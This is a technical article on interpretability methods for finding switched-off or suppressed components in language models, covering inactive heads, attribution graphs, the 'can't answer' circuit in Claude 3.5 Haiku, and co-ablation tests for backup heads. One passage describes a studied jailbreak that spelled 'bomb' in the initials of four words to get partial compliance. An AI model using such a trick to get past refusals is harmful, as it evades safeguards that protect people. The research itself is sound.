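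The length of a head's output is usually a better sign of inactivity than its attention to the first token. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 criteria for inactivity in 14 models. They set a head's output to zero on each input where it met the criterion being tested. Using attention to the first token, they could remove an average of 4.6% of heads while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. Using the best other criterion for each model, they could remove an average of 12.2%. The corresponding figures for the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model were 1.5% and 19.5%. The most successful criterion was usually the average length of a head's output relative to the other heads in its layer. A head can have a small output without attending to the first token, for instance by spreading its attention over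 several tokens with tiny value vectors.

A head that attends mostly to the first token can still affect performance. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that removing some of these heads from multimodal models improved performance, while removing others with similar attention patterns made it worse. The first token's value vectors were short, but not small in every dimension.

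### Turning a query away from one token

The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small also act on queries, but they lower the score of one name. If a suppressor writes $w_s$, it changes the score that a later head gives to position $j$ by

$$\delta_j = \frac{(W_Q w_s)\cdot k_j}{\sigma\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the head's query vector. The ratio of the attention on "Mary" to the attention on "John" is then multiplied by $e^{\delta_{\text{Mary}} - \delta_{\text{John}}}$.

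A small example shows how this differs from deactivating the head. Suppose a head attends to the first token with weight 0.2 and to each of two names with weight 0.4. It copies nothing from the first token. The vectors it copies from the names are perpendicular and have length 1.

| | Before | John's score lowered by 2 | First token's score raised by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on first token | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
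| Weight on "Mary" | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Weight on "John" | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Length of the head's output | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.12 |

Lowering John's score and raising the first token's score both reduce the weight on "John" from 0.40 to 0.08. When John's score falls, the softmax moves most of the lost weight to "Mary", and the head writes slightly more than before, in a different direction. When the first token's score rises, the head stops writing about either name. The S-inhibition heads therefore change what the name movers write but don't stop them from writing. This can still be treated as gating if the target is only what a name mover copies from "John", rather than its whole output.

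Wang and colleagues searched for these heads through the name movers' queries. They had little reason to look at the values, because the name movers copy whatever they attend to. The key for "Mary" probably contains little information about the task, because "Mary" comes early in the sentence. Of all the earlier heads, only the four S-inhibition heads had a large effect through the queries.

The S-inhibition heads write the position of the first "John" without attending to it, so they must get the position from earlier heads. Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with different position information. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% of the amount that patching the S-inhibition heads did. When they changed the names but kept the positions, the effect was less than 8% as large. Removing one of these earlier heads could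 therefore make it look like a suppressor, although it affects the name movers only through other heads.

If the query reduces attention to repeated names, repeating "Mary", the correct answer, should make the model choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. In the sentences that repeat "Mary", the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues caution that they don't fully understand what happens in these sentences.

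### Neurons that do both

The same output vector can both lower a token's logit and change a later head's query. Gerstner and Schütze describe a likely example, neuron 9996 in layer 30 of OLMo-7B. Judging by its weights, it lowers the logits of unusual tokens when the residual stream contains them, and otherwise promotes common English words. It also appears to deactivate 15 of the 32 heads in layer 31, the last layer.

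They used a normalised version of the score from Gurnee and colleagues, the cosine between $w_n$ and $W_Q^{\top} k_1$, which can be compared across heads. Their cut-off was about 0.71, far above the cosine expected by chance in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. If the neuron's score passes this cut-off with the same sign for all 15 heads, the vectors $W_Q^{\top} k_1$ of those heads must have an average pairwise cosine of at least 0.46. One direction in the stream could then suppress much of the layer at once.

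Only 21 of the model's 352,256 neurons passed the cut-off for any head, and 17 of them were also partition neurons, which raise one large group of tokens and lower another. So in this model, the neurons that are strong candidates for deactivating heads usually also affect the output directly.

However, the evidence for neuron 9996 is weak. The analysis uses only the weights, and Gerstner and Schütze call it "quick and dirty". OLMo's neurons are gated, so the activation can have either sign, and a negative activation would make the neuron activate the heads instead of suppressing them. They guessed the usual sign from the cosine between the neuron's two input vectors, which they admit is not very trustworthy. Recording the activations would show which sign is usual. Path ablation could then separate the neuron's two effects by removing its contribution to the logits in one run and to the queries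 of the 15 heads in another.

### From weights to a confirmed pair

The search should start with the weights, because they can be used to score a pair of components without running the model. For a suppressing neuron with output vector $v$, the score is $g \cdot v$ for a target neuron and $D_n$ for a target head. If the head's query turns away from one token, $k_1$ in $D_n$ is replaced by that token's key, which has to come from running the model on a real prompt. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors makes the scores comparable.

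GPT-2 Medium has about 18 million pairs of a neuron and a head in a later layer, so some pairs will score high by chance. If all the vectors were random, the largest cosine would be about 0.17. Candidates should therefore score well above the highest value obtained with the same number of random directions.

The next step is path ablation on prompts where the suspected suppressor is active, removing its contribution only from the target's input and holding the normalisation's scaling factor fixed. A useful control is to remove a random vector of the same length as the suppressor's output instead. If this has a similar effect, the effect is not specific to this pair.

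The last step is to measure how much the target writes with and without the suppressor's contribution. For a neuron, this is the size of its activation times the length of its output vector. For a head, it is the length of the output after the output matrix, compared with the head's typical length on text where it is known to be active. A large change in attention is not enough to show suppression, because the head's attention may have moved from one token with a small value vector to another. If the length stays about the same, splitting the output by source position shows whether the head has been redirected.

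## Why measurements of the intact model miss a switched-off component

Path ablation can confirm a gate once a researcher suspects a particular pair of components. But researchers usually suspect a pair only after seeing some sign of the target component, and the standard measurements are zero or close to zero when the target is switched off.

### What each measurement returns for a silent target

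Take a neuron or learned feature whose activation is exactly zero on the prompt under study.

| Measurement | What it computes | Result for the silent target |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | $u_y \cdot w_t$ | 0, because $w_t = 0$ |
| Zero ablation | change in the logit when 0 replaces $w_t$ | 0, because nothing changes |
| Gradient times activation | slope multiplied by the activation | 0, because the activation is 0 |
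| Gradient at the target's input | slope of the logit at the closed gate | 0 for ReLU, near 0 for a firmly closed GELU or SiLU |
| List of active features | every feature with an activation above 0 | missing from the list |

All five results follow from the same closed gate, so they are not independent evidence that the component has no role. Mean ablation, however, can give a nonzero result. If B in the worked model writes 2 on one prompt in ten, its average is 0.2, and substituting that average raises the logit by 0.2 on a prompt where B is inactive. This measures the effect of a small write from B but doesn't explain why B is inactive.

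Gradients can also miss the suppressor, as in the worked model, but averaging the slope along the path to the new activation largely fixes this. EAP-IG, a circuit-finding method included in *CircuitKIT* (2026), does this averaging, which requires several interpolation steps. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

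A gradient estimate works better for the target when the change in the target's output is taken from a second prompt. In version G of the worked model, the slope of the logit with respect to B's output is 1 even when B writes nothing. If B writes 2 on the second prompt, the estimate correctly gives 2 as the effect of patching in that output. But this requires finding a prompt on which B writes.

### How attribution graphs leave out inactive features

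An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model produced one token on one prompt. To build one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers with a very large set of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. For the chosen prompt, they fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the actual run, and add error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Every feature's pre-activation is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph. The nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The edge from $s$ to $t$ is the source's activation times a fixed weight:

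$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Pruning then removes nodes with little influence on the output. Typically, a tenth of the nodes remain and the explained share of the behaviour falls by only 20%.

Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active at each token. Leaving out the inactive features makes the attribution graph readable, but it assumes that only active features take part in the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can be false, since a model may give a response because some features kept another from activating.

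By the edge formula, a feature with zero activation has all its outgoing edges equal to zero, so pruning would remove it even if someone added it to the graph. Its incoming edges can still be nonzero. Its pre-activation may be the sum of large positive and negative contributions, but the standard graph does not include these contributions.

Attribution graphs show direct negative writes to an output. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has negative edges from basketball features to the logit of "football", because that logit is a node. A feature that is only partly suppressed also stays in the graph, along with the negative edges into it, but the more completely a feature is suppressed, the less of that suppression the graph shows. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses negative edges in an image-generation model to find features that suppress a competing concept. *Detecting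 Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) still defines the feature nodes as those with an activation above zero.

Fixing the attention patterns also hides the gating of attention heads. The graph shows what a head carried from one token to another, but not why the head attended there. A graph of the indirect object task would therefore omit the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers' queries.

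### The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a circuit that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a person. Without the chat format, it continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", so the tendency to decline is part of its trained role as an assistant.

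In the graph for the Batkin question, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. Features that are active on nearly any chat prompt directly activate this group, which suggests that the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names also help activate it, and they seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

A graph for the Jordan question alone would show how the model got from Jordan to basketball but omit the fully suppressed "can't answer" features, so it would give little reason to look for suppression. The researchers knew which features to look for because they had seen them active for Batkin. They then traced the inputs to those features on the Jordan question, where the features were all inactive or more weakly active. Features related to Michael Jordan had activated other features, for known entities and for questions with known answers, and these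 gave negative input to the "can't answer" features.

The researchers tested the circuit by changing the activations of groups of features:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | known-answer and known-entity features raised | names a seemingly random sport, or even chess |
| Jordan's sport | known-answer features inhibited | sometimes answers with words like "Hypothetical" |
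| Jordan's sport | unknown-name features raised | still does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | known-answer features raised | makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | known-answer features strongly inhibited | eventually declines |

Most of the results fit the circuit, but the third fits poorly. If unfamiliar names promote the "can't answer" features, raising the unknown-name features might have been enough to make the model decline. The known-entity features may still have suppressed the refusal, but the experiment does not show this. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, and the researchers concluded they had found only part of the mechanism.

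### What the circuit implies about hallucination

The last two rows of the table concern a real failure. Asked for a paper by Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. Asked about Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not confidently name a paper. Several known-answer and known-entity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none of the known-answer features were active for Batson. Probably the model recognised Karpathy's name, and this suppressed the refusal even though the model did not know the answer.

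On this account, the model has a working mechanism for declining to answer, but familiarity with the name switches it off at the wrong time. Someone who looked only at the features active on the Karpathy prompt could easily conclude that the model had no such mechanism.

Evidence from smaller models suggests caution about how much any single feature contributes. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already found features for known and unknown entities in Google's open model Gemma 2 2B. Adding a large multiple of the unknown-entity feature's direction to the residual stream made the chat model decline almost every question. Raising the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly and, in one example, produced a hallucination.

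Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the strong effect of the unknown-entity feature by pushing it far beyond its natural range. The model then declined 79% of 400 questions about unknown entities, up from 33%. When Che and Li instead set the feature near the 95th percentile of its natural values, the share declined changed by only 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2.

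They also swapped the features' values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Copying the value from the unknown question into the known one reproduced 12% of the natural difference in refusals for the unknown-entity feature and 5% for the known-entity feature. The reverse swap removed 7% and 20% of the difference, respectively. None of the four effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. These results don't refute the Haiku experiments, which changed whole groups of features in a much more capable model. The Haiku experiments are good evidence that known-entity features can suppress a refusal. They are weaker evidence that this suppression determines the outcome in most ordinary cases, because the changes were unnaturally large.

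Training a model to decline more often may not fix errors like the Karpathy one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations with similar internal states from those whose internal states vary with the subject. The refusal rate on the subject-specific kind was only 28% after training on 1,000 examples of the more uniform kind, and only 33% after training on 1,000 subject-specific examples. The paper's explanation is the variety of the internal states. This is compatible with the known-entity explanation but does not test it.

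### Filtering out the strongest suppressors

A connection exists whether or not its target is active, so it can be studied through weights that hold across all prompts. For a transcoder, the direct weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ is the inner product of what $i$ writes before $j$'s layer with the vector $j$ reads. But because millions of features share one residual stream, many large weights are accidental and connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference.

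To remove it, they weight each connection by how strongly the two features are active together:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution, and its averages are taken over many tokens. The formula recovers many sensible connections, but it fails when one component gates another. If $i$ always prevents $j$ from activating, then $a_i a_j$ is zero at every token, so the formula misses the connection.

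A small example shows how perverse the result can be. Suppose $j$ receives an input of 2 at half of all tokens, $i$ is active with strength 1 at a tenth of them, and the two are independent. With $V_{ij} = -3$, the input to $j$ falls from 2 to −1 whenever $i$ is active, so $j$ is silent and the weighted connection is exactly 0. With $V_{ij} = -1$, $j$ stays active at half strength. The features are then active together at 5% of tokens, and the formula gives

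$$\frac{0.05 \times 1 \times 1}{0.45 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 1} \times (-1) \approx -0.05$$

The filter selects connections between features that occur together, so it keeps the weak suppressor and discards the strong one. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that any filter of this kind will miss connections in which one feature consistently prevents another from activating.

Their study of two-digit addition used a filter that avoids this problem. They kept every feature that was active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems and examined the unweighted connections among those features. A suppressor and its target can both pass this filter even if they are never active on the same problem. However, the filter only works within a narrow domain chosen in advance, and it may leave in some accidental connections.

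### Ways to find an inactive feature

In a review of circuit research by several laboratories, Neel Nanda and Jack Lindsey list how to find important suppressive edges as an open question. The existing methods all require a guess about what to look for, a lot of computation, or both.

Comparing contrasting prompts is the best-established method for finding inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues used pairs of questions about known and unknown entities and kept the features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. This reduces millions of inactive features to a manageable list, and they expect the method to be central to many future analyses. But the researcher has to know which contrast matters, since comparing two famous athletes would not have revealed the "can't answer" features. The prompts should also be as similar as possible in other respects, because every other difference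 adds features to the list.

Once a feature is on the list, researchers can add it to the graph by hand and trace its negative inputs. But choosing features by hand makes attribution graphs less able to suggest mechanisms nobody had thought of, which is their main advantage. The edges also describe the transcoder, which may work differently from the model. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. A negative edge is therefore a good reason to run an intervention, but not a substitute for one.

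Ameisen and colleagues also suggest looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. In the graph's own terms, if a feature $t$ has pre-activation $h_t$ and threshold $\theta_t$, removing the direct contribution of $s$ would activate it when

$$h_t - A_{s \to t} > \theta_t$$

With $h_t = -1$, $A_{s \to t} = -3$ and a threshold of 0, removing the suppressor raises the pre-activation to 2, and the feature becomes active. This search doesn't require guessing the target, but it has too many pairs to check. At 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 possible suppressors, and checking each against 30 million features at the last token would mean up to 141 billion pairs. The search would also miss a target when two suppressors are present and either alone is enough to keep it inactive, and it would turn up features that sit just below their threshold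 for no important reason. A release test, which removes a suspected suppressor and records what becomes active, is more practical because it starts from far fewer candidates.

### Suppressed, or never activated

An inactive feature may also have no suppressor. In one jailbreak that Anthropic's researchers studied, the prompt spelled out "bomb" in the initials of four words and asked how to make one. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the word, began to comply, and refused only in the next sentence. The attribution graph did not explain why the model hadn't refused sooner. The researchers suspected that it had not yet connected the word with the request for instructions. When they strongly activated a "make a bomb" feature at that word, features for harmful requests became active, and the model could refuse immediately. This suggests that the refusal features had been inactive because they lacked positive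 input, not because something suppressed them.

In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, a study of vision models, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argue that ReLU makes the usual interpretability tools unsuited to inhibition. Most of these tools explain a feature through the images that activate it most. ReLU turns every negative pre-activation into zero, so the network has no use for the difference between slightly and strongly negative values. The images that give the most negative pre-activation may therefore reveal little about what inhibits a feature. In the later layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, these images seemed to have no meaningful relation to the most exciting ones.

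Hamblin and colleagues look for images that strongly excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. They estimate how much each unit in an earlier layer contributes to the feature's pre-activation, then add up the positive contributions ($E^+$) and the negative ones ($E^-$) separately. If both are large for an image, the feature would have been active without the inhibition.

The same calculation separates versions G and N of the worked model, in both of which B has a pre-activation of −1. In G, $E^+$ is 2 and $E^-$ is 3. In N both are 0, and the −1 is a constant. For an inactive feature in a language model, one could sum its positive and negative incoming edges in the same way. A high $E^+$ would suggest that the feature was suppressed, while a low one would suggest that it had received little activating input.

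High values of both measures suggest inhibition but don't establish it. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must let them overlap, and negative weights help cancel the overlap. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six inputs. With 12 hidden neurons, each input contributed only to its own output. With fewer neurons, inputs also contributed positively and negatively to unrelated outputs, which is the same pattern that real inhibition produces.

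### Explaining where a head attends

Finding what keeps an attention head away from a token requires explaining the attention scores themselves. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, do this by describing the residual stream at both positions as a sum of features. Suppose features with directions $f_m$ have activations $a_m$ at the position that attends, and features with directions $g_n$ have activations $b_n$ at the position it might attend to. The score, before scaling, is then

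$$\sum_{m,n} a_m b_n \; f_m^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, g_n \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and a negative term lowers the head's attention to that token. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. This shows which scores are worth explaining.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow. The researchers found "concordance" heads, which attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and "discordance" heads, which attend to it when the colour is wrong. Yellow and banana features together raise the attention score in the concordance heads and lower it in the discordance heads, while red and banana features do the reverse. When the statement is correct, this lower score keeps the discordance heads from attending to "banana", which a graph with fixed attention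 patterns would not show. When the researchers strengthened a red feature and weakened a yellow one in the queries of these heads, attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

The method requires a separate set of features for the residual stream at every layer. These features replace the transcoder's, so the contributions through MLP layers are no longer exactly linear and may hold only for the particular prompt. The number of terms also grows quickly, since 100 active features at each of two positions give 10,000 pairs for a single head. The terms explain each token's score separately, but the softmax makes the attention a token receives depend on the other tokens' scores too. A head may give a token little attention because a negative term lowered its score, or because something raised another token's score. The negative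 terms for every token are available, but Kamath and colleagues still look for the important ones by hand because they have no automatic way to pick them out.

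## Removing a suspected suppressor to see what becomes active

A release test requires a guess about which components are suppressors, but not about which components they suppress. Gong and colleagues developed the most complete version, conditional co-ablation. They designed it to find backup components, which take over when others fail, but the same comparison works for any set of components that may keep others from activating.

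### The procedure and its cost

1. Choose a set of components to remove, $S$, and prompts on which they are active.
2. Run the intact model and save its logits, $z_0$. Run it again without $S$ and save $z_S$.
3. For every other component $u$, run the model without $u$, which gives $z_u$, and without both $S$ and $u$, which gives $z_{S+u}$.
4. Compute how much the size of $u$'s effect grows once $S$ is gone:

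$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{size}(z_S - z_{S+u}) - \text{size}(z_0 - z_u)$$

5. Rank the components by growth and examine those at the top.

The size of a change in the logits, $v$, is its variance across the vocabulary, averaged over the prompts:

$$\text{size}(v) = \text{average of } \sum_y p_y\,(v_y - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_y p_y v_y$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $y$. Subtracting $\bar v$ removes any shift that all logits share.

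Scoring $n$ components takes $2n + 2$ forward passes over the prompts and no gradients. Scoring all the attention heads in GPT-2 small on 48 prompts took about six seconds. The 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes. At GPT-2 small's rate per component, its 36,864 neurons would take about 25 minutes, but a transcoder's millions of features would take too long to score without some way to narrow them down.

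Weighting by $p_y$ can make a suppressed answer hard to find. Suppose removing $u$ lowers the logit of a single token by 2. If the intact model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the size is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 2^2 = 1$. If the probability was 0.001, the size is 0.004. A successful suppressor makes its target's token unlikely, so the release may add very little to this score. It is safer to also measure the effect on the suspected token's own logit, or to use the plain squared length of $v$, which worked nearly as well in GPT-2 small.

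### Two propositions about what removal reveals

Proposition 1 states that a perfectly dormant component and an irrelevant one can look identical in the intact model. The proof constructs an example with two components, $b$ and $n$, that both have an activation of 1. Let $q$ be 1 when $S$ is present and 0 when it is not. The logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

where $a_b$ is the activation of $b$ and $w$ is some direction in the logits. While $S$ is present, the bracket equals 1 whatever $b$ does. Removing $b$ changes nothing, and the slope with respect to $a_b$ is 0. The same is true of $n$, which does not appear in the formula. After $S$ is removed, the bracket equals $a_b$, so removing $b$ takes away $w$, while removing $n$ still changes nothing. Any score based on a component's own activation, slope and single-ablation effect must therefore rank $b$ and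 $n$ equally, but $b$ has positive growth and $n$ has none.

The proposition covers only those three measurements, so it might still be possible to find $b$ from the weights, from other prompts or from its relation to other components. In GPT-2 small, for example, Gong and colleagues could find most backup heads without removing anything by checking which heads attend to the right name.

Proposition 2 explains what growth adds up. For a set of two components, $s_1$ and $s_2$, the change in $u$'s effect is

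$$(z_S - z_{S+u}) - (z_0 - z_u) = I_{u,s_1} + I_{u,s_2} + I_{u,s_1,s_2}$$

where each $I$ is the part of a joint effect that smaller groups of the same components do not explain. For larger sets, the sum includes every combination of $u$ with members of $S$.

The worked model with two gates shows why the last term matters. Either gate alone is enough to keep B inactive, so both pairwise interactions are 0, but the three-way interaction is 2. Removing the whole set therefore finds B, while testing pairs would miss it. In GPT-2 small, however, the higher-order terms mattered little, since a score built only from pairs did almost as well. The pairs-only score did need twice as many forward passes.

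The proposition describes the change in the effect, whereas the score compares sizes. If removing $S$ changes an effect from −1 to +1, the effect has changed by 2 but the growth is 0. The score can therefore miss components whose effects change sign, unless one also checks the sign of each effect.

### Finding the backup heads in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the indirect object task, with the three name mover heads as $S$ and the other 141 heads as candidates. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. They checked whether growth ranked the eight documented backup heads above the other candidates. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other candidate, so 0.5 is chance.

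| Heads ranked by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect in the intact model (single ablation) | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth | 0.941 |
| Ratio of the effects after and before removal | 0.984 |

Ranking heads by their effect after the removal works less well than ranking them by how much their effect grows, because it also favours heads that were already important. Even with an AUC of 0.941, the top-ranked heads still need to be checked by hand, because only four of the top eight and about six of the top 20 are documented backups.

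The comparison is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads changed. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to build a second list of five heads that attend to the right name and copy what they attend to, but contribute little to the answer. Growth distinguished these heads from the others with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

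They also checked whether any equally damaging removal would activate the same heads. They sampled 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much their removal hurt task performance, and in total effect on the output.

| Removed set | AUC for the documented backups |
|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.94 |
| One name mover | 0.94 |
| Name movers and four unrelated heads | 0.74 |
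| S-inhibition heads | 0.69 |
| Matched wrong sets | about 0.40 |
| Induction heads | 0.36 |

The result depends on which heads are removed as well as how much their removal disturbs the model. Removing an incomplete set worked well here, but including unrelated heads made the ranking worse.

Normalisation does not explain the result either. When Gong and colleagues fixed the scaling factors at their values from the intact run, the AUC rose to 0.983. The backup heads kept about 81% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. This supports fixing the scaling factors by default.

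### The freezing test

Growth shows that a head matters more after the removal. To find out whether the head's response is what preserves the behaviour, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held selected heads at their outputs from the intact run. These heads could still write, but they could not react. If $m$ is the logit difference and $X$ the selected heads, the loss from freezing is

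$$m(S \text{ removed}) - m(S \text{ removed},\; X \text{ frozen})$$

Freezing the eight documented backup heads caused a drop of 0.57, and freezing the eight heads with the most growth caused one of 0.90. Freezing eight random heads caused an average drop of 0.27, with a large spread. So the heads with the most growth account for part of the repair.

However, freezing heads can also lower the logit difference substantially when they are not backups. Freezing the eight heads with the highest gradient-based scores lowered it by 1.36, although none of them is a documented backup. A head that normally writes against "Mary" also helps preserve the answer if it does so less strongly after the removal. Freezing that head keeps its opposition at the original strength, which lowers the logit difference.

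The direct contributions to the logit difference show how much of the repair came from outside the backups:

| Heads | Intact | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups gained 1.11 and the other 133 heads together gained 1.16, so the backups supplied only about half of the recovery among the heads. The other 133 include the negative name movers.

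### Weaker results on other mechanisms

Only the indirect object task has documented backup heads, so Gong and colleagues used the freezing test as the standard elsewhere. They removed four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, using three prompt styles for each, and compared every remaining head's growth with the repair it carried on separate prompts. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only +0.123, with a 95% interval from 0.047 to 0.201. It was highest for the name movers, at 0.204, and close to zero for the duplicate token heads, at 0.030.

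A correlation this low means growth is a poor predictor of the order of most heads. Many heads probably do almost nothing in either test, so their order is mostly noise. The result supports using growth to shortlist heads, which still need a freezing test.

They also removed induction heads from eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters. In all eight, removing another ten heads chosen by growth did more damage than removing ten random ones. Averaged over model families, the damage was 6.70 times as large. Choosing heads by the best gradient-based score from the intact model gave a ratio of 6.86, so growth had no clear advantage in this test. These results show that the chosen heads matter for the behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that the heads were dormant.

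### Checking that the component was inactive before

A component also shows growth if it was active all along but a reactive write was cancelling it. In the worked model, B shows the same growth in version R as in version G. Rushing and Nanda call the same pattern anti-erasure when researchers ablate an earlier component and a later one stops cancelling it.

The simplest check is the order of the components. A component can respond to a removal only if it comes after something that was removed. Two of the eight documented backups, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as the earliest name movers, so their outputs cannot change when the name movers are removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* leaves these two out of its analysis for this reason. Any growth they show must come from later components or from normalisation.

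For a later component, the next step is to compare its output before and after the removal. In G, B's output goes from 0 to 2, while in R it is 2 both times. The documented backups match neither version exactly. Their output vectors were on average only 15% longer after the removal, although their direct contribution to the answer tripled. Head 10.6, for example, already gave "Mary" 29% of its attention in the intact model, and its contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21. As a group, the backups wrote too much in the intact model to count as dormant.

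Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter. The backups' outputs grew by nearly the same amount at each step, to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times their original length. The results showed no sign of a threshold, although averaging over many prompts could hide one.

Freezing B can also distinguish the two versions. If we remove A and hold B at its original output, the logit falls from 2 to 0 in G but stays at 2 in R, because B was already writing 2 in R.

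Path patching from the suspected suppressor to the target then tests whether the suppression is direct. If fully removing the suppressor activates the target but patching only the direct path does not increase the target's output, the effect passes through another component, which may be what actually keeps the target from activating.

### Choosing the set to remove

Gong and colleagues take $S$ as given and treat finding it as a separate problem. Candidate suppressors can be chosen by their negative direct attributions or by weights that would close a target's gate. An ordinary importance ranking is less suitable because a gate can have no measurable gradient effect when its target is fully inactive.

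Similar candidates should go into the same set, because removing them one at a time can miss their effect. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), removing a group of 21 heads from Qwen-VL 7B, a model that takes both images and text, changed the answer on many examples. In 85.5% of these, no single head's removal was enough to change the answer. In the smaller PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, so the amount of redundancy has to be measured for each model.

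An importance ranking is a reasonable way to choose $S$ when looking for a backup for a behaviour with no known circuit. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models decide whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. A person is more likely after "The bridge was inspected by the", and a thing is more likely after "The bridge was flooded by the". They ranked the connections between components with a gradient method and removed the top 20, which left less than 6% of the behaviour in every model. They then tried many other sets of 20 from further down the ranking, and the most damaging of these still left 58%. A control like this shows that the chosen set matters more to the behaviour than lower-ranked sets of the same size, before anyone looks for what replaces it.

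Repeating the test with smaller and larger sets is also worthwhile. If the same component becomes active each time, the finding does not depend on exactly where the set ends.

### Choosing the replacement value

Gong and colleagues' ranking changed little whether they used zeros, averages or values from other prompts as replacements, with AUCs from 0.941 for zeros to 0.974 for averages. When they used a random replacement, they drew it once for each head and used it in both halves of the comparison. Otherwise, a difference between two draws could be mistaken for growth.

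That agreement may not carry over to suppressors, because mean ablation leaves a constant suppressor in place. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* gives a way to see what each replacement does. Take two matched prompts that call for opposite answers, and suppose a component's activation is 3 on the current prompt and 1 on the other. The midpoint, 2, removes the difference between the prompts, and a value of 1 reverses it. Zero goes further than either prompt ever would. In general, a replacement value $v$ has the strength

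$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint and $\Delta$ is the other prompt's activation minus the current one's. The intact value gives $\lambda = 1$, the midpoint 0 and the other prompt's value −1. In this example, zero gives −2.

Mean ablation, which here replaces a component's output with its average over both kinds of prompt, on average gives a value near the midpoint between the two prompts' values, but it can be far from the midpoint for a particular pair. It fell outside the range between the two values for 40% of pairs in head 9.6 and 8% in head 9.9. Replacing the output with one from a random prompt in a balanced set leaves the component roughly unchanged about half the time and roughly reverses it the other half.

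For a release test, the most informative replacement for the suppressor's activation is often its value on a closely matched prompt where it is inactive. This removes the suppression without creating an activation that the model never produces. Zero ablation is useful as a second run because it also removes a suppressor that is active on every prompt.

### Telling release from damage

An ablation can also activate a component that no suppressor was keeping inactive. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push activations outside the range found on ordinary inputs. Many of these changes are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, and the output can still look like what the researcher expected.

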